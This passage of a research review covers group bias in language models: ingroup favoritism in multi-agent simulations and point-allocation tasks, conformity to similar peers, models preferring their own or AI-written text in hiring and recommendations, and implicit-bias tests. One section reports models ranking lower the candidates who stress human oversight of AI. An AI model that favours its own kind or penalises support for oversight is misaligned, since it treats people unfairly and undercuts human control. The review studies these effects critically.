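All six models favored their own group when the labels were visible, by +0.011 to +0.054 per action, which led to trust gaps of +0.014 to +0.100. Both measures were close to zero in every model when the labels were hidden.

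Qwen3 complimented and cooperated with ingroup members more often than outgroup members, by 14.6 and 15.8 percentage points respectively. Multiplying each difference by the trust that the action adds gives Qwen3's action difference of about 0.054 (0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20). It gave outgroup members neutral acknowledgments instead, and no model criticized or gossiped more once the labels were visible. The agents mostly withheld friendliness from the outgroup rather than attacking it, which fits Brewer's argument that favoritism does not require hostility.

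The visible version showed group labels up to 21 times per turn because each entry in the list of trust scores had one. When Lee reduced this to two mentions, the agent's own group and its partner's, the trust gap shrank to 34% of its original size for Llama and 80% for Mistral.

### How the rules produce the trust gap

The trust gap depends on the simulation's rules as well as on the model. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs, so over 500 turns an agent acts toward each peer about 1.3 times. Because friendly actions raise trust on both sides, each trust score changes up to about 2.6 times. Multiplying Qwen3's action difference by 2.6 gives a gap of 0.14, but the recorded gap is 0.100, probably in part because trust cannot rise above 1. If friendly actions had raised trust on one side only, the same choices would have produced about half the gap. Lee therefore treats the action difference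 as the main measure of the model's behavior.

The gap was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects longer deployments to produce larger gaps. Under these rules, however, the gap would eventually close. Trust scores have a ceiling, the agents rarely did anything to lower them, and outgroup members still received many friendly actions, so their scores would approach the ceiling too.

Other rules could make the separation permanent, for example if agents chose their own partners and avoided those they trusted less. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a bias based on arbitrary labels can lead to four collective outcomes, depending on how strong the bias is and how many agents have it. The figures from Lee's simulation are therefore evidence that the models respond to labels, but not a forecast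 of inequality in a real system.

### Why scarcity did not widen the gap

Lee found no significant increase in bias under scarcity in any of the six models, and the average trust gap was smaller in all of them. Scarcity should have increased the bias if clashing interests cause hostility between groups.

This is partly because the budget limited some of the actions through which models had favored their own group. Once an agent had used its two high-value actions, the simulation replaced any further attempt with a neutral acknowledgment. OLMo had cooperated in 68% of its turns when the labels were visible. Under scarcity, about 77% of its actions toward each group were neutral, so few of its actions could show favoritism.

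This does not explain Llama's behavior. In the scarcity version, Llama rarely used the restricted actions and mostly gave compliments, which were unlimited. It complimented 96.2% of its ingroup partners and 90.9% of its outgroup partners, so it treated nearly everyone the same way. Showing the model a budget may have made an unlimited action the obvious choice, but Lee did not test this.

The scarcity version also did not put the groups in competition, because each agent had its own budget and one group's spending took nothing from the other. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the agents would behave if Kappa and Tilon competed for a single prize.

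### Why a count of actions misses the bias

Suppose agents act 100 times toward each group and give 160 compliments in total. They might compliment each group 80 times, or their ingroup 90 times and the outgroup 70 times. A log that counts actions only by type would be identical in both cases.

Lee's results came close to this example. Making the labels visible changed the share of each action by at most 0.6 percentage points in Llama and 1.3 points in Gemma. In Qwen3, about 10 points shifted from compliments toward cooperation, which looks like a society becoming friendlier.

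Lee concludes that standard audits of action logs cannot detect the discrimination, but this is true only of audits that ignore who received each action. The simulation recorded both the actor and the target, so a table of actions by both agents' groups reveals the bias. Detecting it is harder in a deployed system, where the auditor may not know which groups matter or who belongs to them.

### Dividing points between schoolchildren

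*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to Tajfel's. In it, 64 agents created with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each played a boarding-school student in one of two randomly assigned groups. An agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. In one table, column 7 gave each student 12 points, while column 4 gave the first student 15 and the second 9.

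When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose about column 6.9 on average, close to the middle. When one was from the ingroup and the other from the outgroup, the average was 4.17, which gave the ingroup student roughly 15 points and the outgroup student 9. Wang and colleagues swapped the rows to check that the agents did not simply prefer low column numbers, and the choices reversed as expected.

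Two other tables varied how many points the outgroup student lost for each point the ingroup student gained. The average choice was 4.67 when the loss was about two points and 2.84 when it was about half a point, so favoritism was stronger when it did less harm. But one agent chose 19 points for a student in its own group and −14 for the other, explaining that it wanted to support its own group member.

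In a second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The favoritism disappeared. The average choices between groups were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95 in the three tables and did not differ significantly from choices within a group.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses a bias it would otherwise show. The experiment is compatible with this explanation, but it tested only one small model, GPT-4o mini. Describing the outgroup as human also made the boundary between the groups less arbitrary, and mentioning real people may simply have made the model more cautious. The experiment does not establish a general preference for humans or for AI systems. That would require other comparisons, such as testing whether a model trusts copies of itself.

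The agents may also have had a strategic reason to favor their own group. According to the prompt, an agent's final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent might have favored its group because it expected members to support one another, although the allocations were anonymous, so others could not directly reciprocate its choice.

### When generosity has a cost

In both experiments, the agent lost little or nothing by favoring the ingroup. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this affects favoritism. In one version of the task, an agent had to divide ten points between an ingroup member and an outgroup member. In the other, it could also keep points for itself.

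Of the 15 OpenAI models in the main comparison, 12 showed a large effect of the label in the free version. Their median favoritism was about 6 points out of 10, and it fell to about 2 when they could keep points. Being able to keep points apparently made the models less inclined to act on group membership, but part of the fall is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally.

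In Chen's results, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism based on the label alone, in either version. Findings from Lee's 7-to-12-billion-parameter models and GPT-4o mini therefore can't be assumed to hold for the newest models. But the bias is not limited to weaker models and does not decline steadily with capability. In the free version, GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, favored the ingroup by 1.6 points, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra favored it by 9.6.

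### Believing the peer who seems similar

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would accept a wrong answer because it came from someone like themselves. They gave an agent a persona (a short description of a person) and had it answer a multiple-choice question alone. Two peers, one with a persona similar to the agent's and one with a dissimilar persona, then gave their answers without arguments, and the agent answered again.

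In the main test, both peers gave wrong answers, and the researchers counted how often the agent abandoned a correct answer for each peer's answer. They call the difference between the two rates the tribe coefficient. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the coefficient rose as the gap in similarity between the two peers widened. It rose from 4.3 percentage points at the smallest gap to 20.8 at the largest for GPT-4o, from 1.0 to 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3, and from 0 to 35.5 for Qwen3-8B.

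The agents also made poor use of correct answers from dissimilar peers. At the largest gap in similarity, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when only the similar peer was right. When only the dissimilar peer was right, its accuracy was 58.0%, barely above the 52.8% it scored when both were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from a correct dissimilar peer. Qwen3-8B did benefit from one, scoring 49.8% compared with 28.1% when both were wrong, but it scored 86.1% when the similar peer was right.

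Similarity mattered much less when the agent heard from only one peer than when two peers disagreed and it had to choose between them. With one peer, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5% and 72.6%. Most of the errors in this version came from the agent following its peer regardless of similarity.

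A persona gives information about the person, so these groups are not minimal. In the paper's sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who values intuition. Trusting the data scientist could reflect a judgment about competence. Such judgments should partly cancel out over many different personas, unless the personas written to be "completely unrelated" also tend to sound less qualified. Hiding the peers' personas brought the tribe coefficient close to zero, which shows that the descriptions cause the effect, but not whether they do so through similarity or apparent competence.

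Lei and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the bias in GPT-4o. The most effective was also the simplest, an instruction to judge each answer on factual correctness and ignore any similarity to the person giving it. The next best had the agent list reasons why each answer might be wrong and then why each might be right. The least effective had it imagine the views of a logician and a skeptic. The best prompt named the exact bias the researchers were measuring, so its success does not show that a general request to be fair would work, or that the prompt would reduce biases it does not mention.

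### New biases from early experience

A model can also begin without any preference between two groups and develop one from its own decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had models assign tasks to members of artificial demographic groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models still came to sort the groups into different tasks, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants. The problem was worse in newer and larger models.

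The likely mechanism is too little exploration. Suppose members of groups A and B each have an 80% chance of succeeding at a job, and an employer tries one person from each. There is a 32% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. If the employer then always hires from the group with the better record, the group whose member failed stays at zero successes and never gets another chance. Later hires seem to confirm the choice because they all come from the favored group.

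This example is simpler than the experiment, but it shows why removing stereotypes from a model's training data would not be enough. The employer started with no stereotype, and each decision looked reasonable given the results so far. Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' inputs and the structure of the problem, and steering the models explicitly. Most of these measures had little effect, but rewarding the models for exploration consistently reduced the sorting.

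Lee's agents responded to an uninformative label, whereas the models Wu and colleagues tested had real but misleading evidence. An audit that gives each case to a fresh copy of a model could miss the second kind of bias, which develops only over a series of decisions with feedback.

### Artificial labels and one-sentence personas

Lee argues that invented labels probably give a lower bound on the bias, because real group names carry associations from the training text. That may hold for some groups, but developers train models to be careful about many real groups, which could reduce or reverse the bias. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, describing the outgroup as human removed it. Some real labels are also not demographic. For example, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines agents that can see their partners' model family, information that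 systems of mixed models often contain anyway.

Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave a minimal-group task to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt named the experiment and used Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups, the model refused to divide the points in 23.8% of trials. Refusals fell to 2.5% when an added sentence described the agent as warm and cooperative, and to 1.9% when it described the agent as skeptical and independent-minded.

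The persona sentence also affected favoritism in the trials the model didn't refuse. Bose measured favoritism as the ingroup's points minus the outgroup's, divided by the total. Across the prompts that named the experiment, this index was between 0.13 and 0.25 with no persona or the warm one, and about 0.08 with the skeptical one. The skeptical sentence also described the agent as comfortable disagreeing with others, so the model may simply have followed an instruction to resist group pressure. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model might have behaved differently in the trials it refused.

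Rewording the task can also change how much group bias a model shows. In Chen's study, ten rounds of interaction increased GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism by 3.8 points, but the increase disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. Results for stronger models were more stable. A single figure for a model's group bias is therefore of limited use unless researchers have checked it with several wordings and personas.

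### Group preference or a familiar script?

Many textbooks and articles describe Tajfel's experiments, so models were very likely trained on accounts of how participants are expected to behave. A model that favors its assigned group may be reproducing those accounts.

Language models can reproduce a known human bias when a prompt names the experiment that demonstrated it. Bose ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant replies. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment did not have this effect on two Llama models. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o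 and Qwen copied reported human behavior even when the reports clearly did not reflect what people preferred. They warn that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling when models learn from them.

The evidence on minimal groups is less clear. With no persona or the warm persona, gpt-oss-120B had a favoritism index of 0.22 to 0.25 with the Klee and Kandinsky groups, and 0.13 to 0.15 with nonsense labels assigned by a coin flip. The drop suggests that the model's familiarity with the original study contributes to the effect. But the prompts named the experiment, so these figures can't show how much favoritism would remain without that hint.

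Lee's simulation is harder to recognize because it has no payoff tables or famous painters, but the agents' stated reasons suggest a broader kind of imitation. Qwen3 explained one neutral response by saying "Since we are from rival groups", although the prompt had not mentioned any rivalry. The model may have been imitating the many stories in which two named groups are rivals. However, most of the stated reasons did not mention groups, and a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its choice.

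Lee tried to rule out simple compliance with the prompt by telling the agents explicitly that group cohesion could bring an advantage. For four of the six models, the effect relative to the variation between runs was smaller than with the neutral prompt, which Lee takes as evidence against compliance. But with the new instructions, Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave compliments in 98 to 99% of turns. That left almost no room for favoritism, so the comparison does not rule out compliance.

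Chen has the best evidence that models are not just reciting Tajfel's findings. Agents read a record of ten earlier rounds before dividing points, which they could also keep for themselves. When the record showed each group favoring itself, GPT-4.1 favored its own group by 6.4 points. When it showed everyone splitting the points evenly, GPT-4.1 favored its own group by 0.8 points, and when it showed the agent's own group favoring the other group, GPT-4.1 favored the other group by 6.4 points. All 15 OpenAI models reversed direction in this way, although the effect was small in the weakest. Reciting Tajfel's findings would not lead a model to favor the other group.

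Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. Some of the reversal may have a simpler explanation. An agent whose own group favors outsiders presumably also receives less from that group, so it may be repaying individuals. When Chen set an individual's record against the group's, the 11 stronger OpenAI models followed the individual's. Neither explanation requires attachment to a group. The experiment also does not explain why a label alone produces favoritism when there is no history, and imitation of familiar experiments and stories remains a good explanation.

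If agents are reciting favoritism from a textbook, it should fade when the situation no longer resembles the textbook, but if they are copying observed behavior, they can pick up discrimination from any record that contains it. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions when agents created their own history, but favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading a record in which each group had favored itself. Claude Opus 5.5 responded less symmetrically to the two kinds of favoritism. It favored the other group by 3.2 points after a record in which its own group had done so, but favored its own group by only 0.8 points after a record of ingroup favoritism.

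## Whether models favor themselves and other AI systems

Most of the experiments on model agents used groups defined in the prompt. A model also has affiliations outside any experiment: it has a name, a company made it, and it is an AI system. If models favor whatever shares them, the bias could affect any ranking in which one AI system judges work that another helped write.

A model could prefer AI-written work for three reasons. It might favor the work because an AI wrote it, which would be a group preference. It might favor fluent or familiar text regardless of who wrote it. Or the AI-written work might be better. Researchers can separate these reasons by changing the apparent author while keeping the text the same, or by hiding the author and comparing the texts.

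### A preference that follows the name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic word-association task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and wrote one of them after each word in a list of good and bad words. On their developers' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered in their own favor for 87 to 98% of the words.

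The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through the API, the interface for programmers, where it favored itself for 51 to 53% of the words. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions include the model's name and that the API provides no such instructions. When they added one line identifying the model as ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 94% against Gemini and 91% against Claude. When the line instead identified the model as Gemini, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini for 0.2% of the words.

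Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception to the reversal, showing no clear preference between the two names when told it was ChatGPT. But the preference extended to the models' makers. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words when given its own name and 10% when given its rival's. The preference also transferred to a fictional model, Kingo, and Kingo's fictional maker.

Familiar style and better quality can't explain these results, because the words stayed the same and only the assigned identity changed. Role-playing is harder to rule out, since a model told that it is ChatGPT may be playing a character who speaks well of itself. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation because an instruction to be neutral barely reduced the effect, but the model still had its assigned identity when it received that instruction. Either way, one sentence can shift the preference to a fictional company,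 so it isn't loyalty to the model's actual maker.

The models also showed this preference when rating people and products, though the effect was much smaller. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a medical chatbot, security software built on one of the models, and a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. For example, when GPT-4o was assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When it was assigned the Gemini identity, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12.

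### Following peers of the same kind

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether models are more likely to accept a wrong answer from their own kind. They used questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed it the same wrong answer from seven scripted participants. Without group labels, the 12 open models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The labels changed this rate:

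| Grouping | All seven from the model's group | All seven from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The participants answered with only a letter, so writing style had no effect. The models might still have treated an AI label as a sign of competence on exam questions, but that can't explain the effect of the colors, which was more than twice as large as that of the AI and human labels. The prompt also described the AI participants as "AI assistants like you", which explicitly told the model that they were similar to it.

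The 11.8% rate for human majorities did not differ significantly from the rate without labels, which fits the lack of bias against humans in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

When a majority from the model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from one outsider raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three groupings. In Asch's experiments with people, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

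### Choosing between human and AI descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same five models then compared human and model descriptions, without being told who wrote them, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. Human research assistants made the same choices for the texts written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

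| Item | GPT-4's text chosen by models | GPT-4's text chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

These percentages don't measure how much a model would give up to get the item described by an AI. The product prompt in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the study's preprint, requires a choice even if the products are functionally identical, so a slight preference for one description could decide nearly every case.

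Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders because models often favor the item in a particular position. A model that always picks the first item would then choose the AI text exactly half the time, so position bias can't create an apparent preference for AI text. A strong position bias can still hide a real preference, however. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that order alone decided a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded position.

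The human comparison is meant to limit how much of the preference better writing could explain. It is most convincing for products, where the models chose GPT-4's text 53 percentage points more often than people did, and where the models wrote their descriptions from features extracted from the human ones. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

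### Each model's own style, or a shared taste?

A model that likes AI text might be responding to its own style or to features that many models share. Żatuchin separated these with the equation

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is how often model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human text. The term $a_i$ captures how much all the models like *i*'s writing, and $b_j$ captures how much *j* likes AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra preference for its own writing.

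Across the three types of item, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five points, but it could have missed a smaller one. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest, but the calculations use the original study's public data.

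Newer models sometimes favor their own writing. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score 90 texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on a ten-point scale. When the filename didn't name an author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than the other scores predicted, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. Without author labels, these differences must come from the texts.

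### Changing the label

Haverals and Martin (2025) found in *The human-authorship halo* that labeling a text as AI-written lowered its score, which is evidence against models preferring AI as a group. They paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Thirteen models then chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style.

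Without labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. That share fell to 29.8% when the labels were correct and rose to 64.1% when they were swapped. Swapping the labels moved people's choices in the same direction, but by 13.7 points, compared with 34.3 for the models. Haverals and Martin got comparable results with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain the effect.

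Popov also tested labels, using four human-written documents whose filenames suggested different authors. On average, naming a judge's own model family instead of a rival changed the score by only −0.10 to +0.05 points. Some effects on individual documents were larger. A Claude label lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for a book excerpt by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. Popov's prompt did not tell the judges which model they were, which may have suppressed the kind of self-preference that Lehr and colleagues found.

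Given these results, a general loyalty to AI probably doesn't explain the choices in Laurito and colleagues' study, because models can prefer AI prose when the author is hidden and still rate it lower when it is labeled as AI-written.

### Fluency or quality?

When the author is hidden, a label can't explain why a model prefers its own text, but familiar style or better writing still could. In a review of related work, Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text they found easier to predict, whoever wrote it, which supports the familiarity explanation. But the same review also cites evidence that strong models often prefer their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are correct.

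Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried to control for quality using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. Models wrote new summary paragraphs from the rest of each résumé, then compared each one with the original. GPT-4o preferred its own version by 98 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, the gap was 82 points, equivalent to choosing its own version about 91% of the time.

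The adjustment covers only the features the researchers measured, so a separate check with 18 human annotators is more informative. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators judged the human version better, so quality as people judge it can't fully explain the preference. Results were less consistent when models' summaries were compared with each other. For example, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points before adjustment.

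Xu and colleagues also told the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary and to focus on content quality. GPT-4o's adjusted preference fell from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA's from 79 to 30. The researchers take these drops as a sign that models recognize their own text, but the instruction to focus on content quality could have reduced the influence of style without any recognition.

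Measurable features of style may explain much of the preference. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters and nine of them score the letters. The scores depended on features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, and the researchers found little sign of a further "writer fingerprint" after accounting for those features. A letter that closely matches the advertisement may deserve some credit, but the same applicant could get a different score by using a different writing tool.

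### What a test of names would miss

In simulated hiring, Xu and colleagues found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. Pagan and colleagues found a smaller effect in a market where every applicant uses AI. Letters from the most favored writing model gained 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the judge saw only the letter. When the judge also saw the CV, the largest gain for any model was 0.12 points. Even then, the worst combination of writing tools displaced about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates.

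An applicant's opinions about AI can also affect how models judge them. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés without changing the qualifications. All seven models they tested preferred candidates who never mentioned AI over candidates who stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. The margin was 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 62 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. However, the models did not consistently reward trust in AI. Gemini 3 Flash preferred a neutral user of AI over an enthusiastic one by 34 points.

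A test that changes only the name on an application can't detect any of these effects. Suppose a ranking model adds *b* points for AI-written text. The test submits the same text under both names, so both versions receive the bonus or neither does, and the difference is zero. But if shares $u_A$ and $u_B$ of two demographic groups use AI to write, the bonus creates an average gap of

$$b(u_A-u_B)$$

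between them. With a bonus of 0.5 points and usage of 60% in one group and 30% in the other, the gap is 0.15 points. Real usage rates would determine which group benefits, and if they were equal, the bonus would still disadvantage the people in both groups who write for themselves.

Sellers face the same problem when an AI shopping assistant ranks their products. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using a good writing model a "gate tax" on people who want fair consideration. They also note that human prose may contain signs of the writer's class, race or nationality that AI prose lacks. Part of the apparent preference for AI could then be a familiar social bias, triggered by how people write rather than by their names.

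## Indirect tests of models that pass explicit ones

In December 2023, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks for social bias, and it did well on all of them. The first, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions whose answers aren't in the accompanying text, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered about 98% of these by replying that it lacked the information. In the second, GPT-4 continued passages about different groups, and the sentiment of its continuations was similar across groups. The third consisted of 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, and GPT-4 answered yes in 90.8% of cases when the person was Black and 89.2% when the person was White.

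Bai and colleagues suspected these benchmarks were too direct to detect the remaining bias, so they designed two indirect tests, one of word associations and one of decisions.

### The Word Association Test

In the Word Association Test, a model receives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, with instructions to write one of the two names or labels after each word and add no other text. For gender and careers, the names might be Ben and Julia, and the list might include "salary", "office", "wedding" and "relatives". Bai and colleagues took their pairs and word lists from 21 existing versions of the IAT, which cover stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

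In one response about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful" and "marvelous", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony" and "nasty".

To score a response, take all the words that the model paired with the first name, and let $p_1$ be the share of them that the stereotype links to that name. Let $p_2$ be the same share for the second name. The printed formula then amounts to

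$$\text{bias}=p_1+p_2-1$$

A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, −1 means that every pairing reverses it, and 0 means no bias. Bai and colleagues illustrate the formula with a response that gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words. The full set of pairings is then:

| | Wedding words | Office words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 3 | 1 | 4 |
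| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They calculate the score as

$$\frac{3}{7}+\frac{6}{7}-1=0.29$$

which divides by the number of words in each set. The printed formula instead divides by the number of words each name received, and gives a different answer:

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{6}{10}-1=0.35$$

When the two sets are the same size, both versions agree on the direction of the bias and on when the score is a perfect 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the printed version gives the higher score whenever one name receives more words than the other. If a model gives Julia one wedding word and Ben the other 13 words, dividing by the size of each set gives a score of 0.14, while the printed formula gives 0.54. Later researchers have used both versions, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

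### The Relative Decision Test

Word associations matter mostly if they affect how a model treats people. In the Relative Decision Test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each person one of two options. The workshops for Ben and Julia come from this test. In another example from Bai and colleagues, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". A decision counts as 1 if it follows the stereotype and 0 if it reverses it, so an unbiased model should average 0.5.

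Bai and colleagues framed every decision as a comparison because research on people suggests that comparisons reveal implicit bias better than separate judgments. The meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues is consistent with this, since IAT scores predicted behavior better when studies compared how people treated two groups.

Because the model writes the profiles itself, bias can enter before the decision. In one sample answer that Bai and colleagues published, the model recommends Daniel over Julia for the career workshop because he has "extensive experience in managing a company". The prompt did not mention any such experience, so the model made it up. An employer would normally supply real information about the candidates, which would leave the model less to invent. The test therefore measures both the details a model makes up about people and how it chooses between them.

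### Results from eight models

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, using over 33,000 different prompts. They report bias on 19 of the 21 topics in each test. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names in the association test, and Buddhism and body weight in the decision test.

The count of 19 includes sexual orientation, where the models favored gay people. It also pools several versions of the prompt. In the main replication, Bai and colleagues found associations in the stereotyped direction on 15 topics. These are some of the averages across the eight models:

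| Topic | Associations (0 is unbiased) | Decisions (0.5 is unbiased) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Dark and light skin | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Race and weapons | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| African American names | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic names | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Gender and careers | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender and science | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.12 | 0.43 |

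Race produced both the strongest associations and some of the weakest. The models readily paired "black" with unpleasant words, guilt and weapons, but showed almost no preference between African American and White surnames. Bai and colleagues describe a small bias against African American names, but the average bias score was slightly below zero in all four versions of the prompt. The decision test for ethnic groups used different material, which indicated a person's background by name or accent, and had the model choose who should apply for which job. GPT-4 tended to recommend White candidates for executive positions and others for clerical ones.

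Bai and colleagues describe a response on gender and science in which GPT-4 assigned five of seven science words to "boy" and five of seven humanities words to "girl". Both versions of the formula give a score of 0.43. They say this makes GPT-4 "250% more likely" to associate science with boys, but five science words is 2.5 times the two given to "girl", or 150% more.

Some results were unstable. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in a pilot study and almost exactly 0 in the main replication a few months later. Its score for Arab names went from 0.56 to −1. The version of GPT-4 and details of the prompts may have changed in between. Scores for "black" and "white" and for skin tone were close to 1 both times.

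Larger models generally had stronger associations, but bias in their decisions did not increase with size. In the main replication, the average association score was 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model, 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment may have erased some information from small models that larger ones retained. A simpler explanation is that a model will pair words roughly at random, and score about 0, if it doesn't understand the task or doesn't know the stereotype. A low score from a weak model is therefore not good evidence of fairness.

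The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts, especially those about guilt and weapons. When they answered, the bias was hard to spot in individual responses. Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's answers through an automated moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the word pairings on Islam, roughly 3% of those on racism and sexuality, and none on the other 18 topics.

### From associations to decisions

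To find out whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They fitted a logistic regression to 617 responses, which gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.457+0.986\,\text{bias}$$

where *p* is the probability that the decision follows the stereotype. Raising the association score by 1 multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by $e^{0.986}$, or about 2.68, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 3.4. Bai and colleagues describe this as an increase in the "chance" of such a decision, but it is an odds ratio. The predicted probability rises from 61% at an association score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1.

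The 61% figure matters as much as the odds ratio for anyone using the test in an audit. GPT-4 tended to make stereotyped decisions even when its word pairings were balanced, so a perfect score on the association test would not mean that its decisions were neutral.

Putting both tasks in one prompt may also have strengthened the link. When GPT-4 made its decision, its context already included its answer pairing "Julia" with "wedding", and it may have stayed consistent with that answer. The two scores had a correlation of 0.65 across topics in this combined version, but the averages that Bai and colleagues published for GPT-4 on the separate tests have a correlation of about −0.1 across the 21 topics.

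Part of the difference comes from the four topics about ethnic groups, for which the association test used pleasant and unpleasant words while the decision test used jobs. Leaving out those topics raises the correlation to about 0.2. Each average decision score also comes from only about 50 answers, so the scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation. Even so, the association test seems to predict decisions mainly when the two tasks share words or a prompt.

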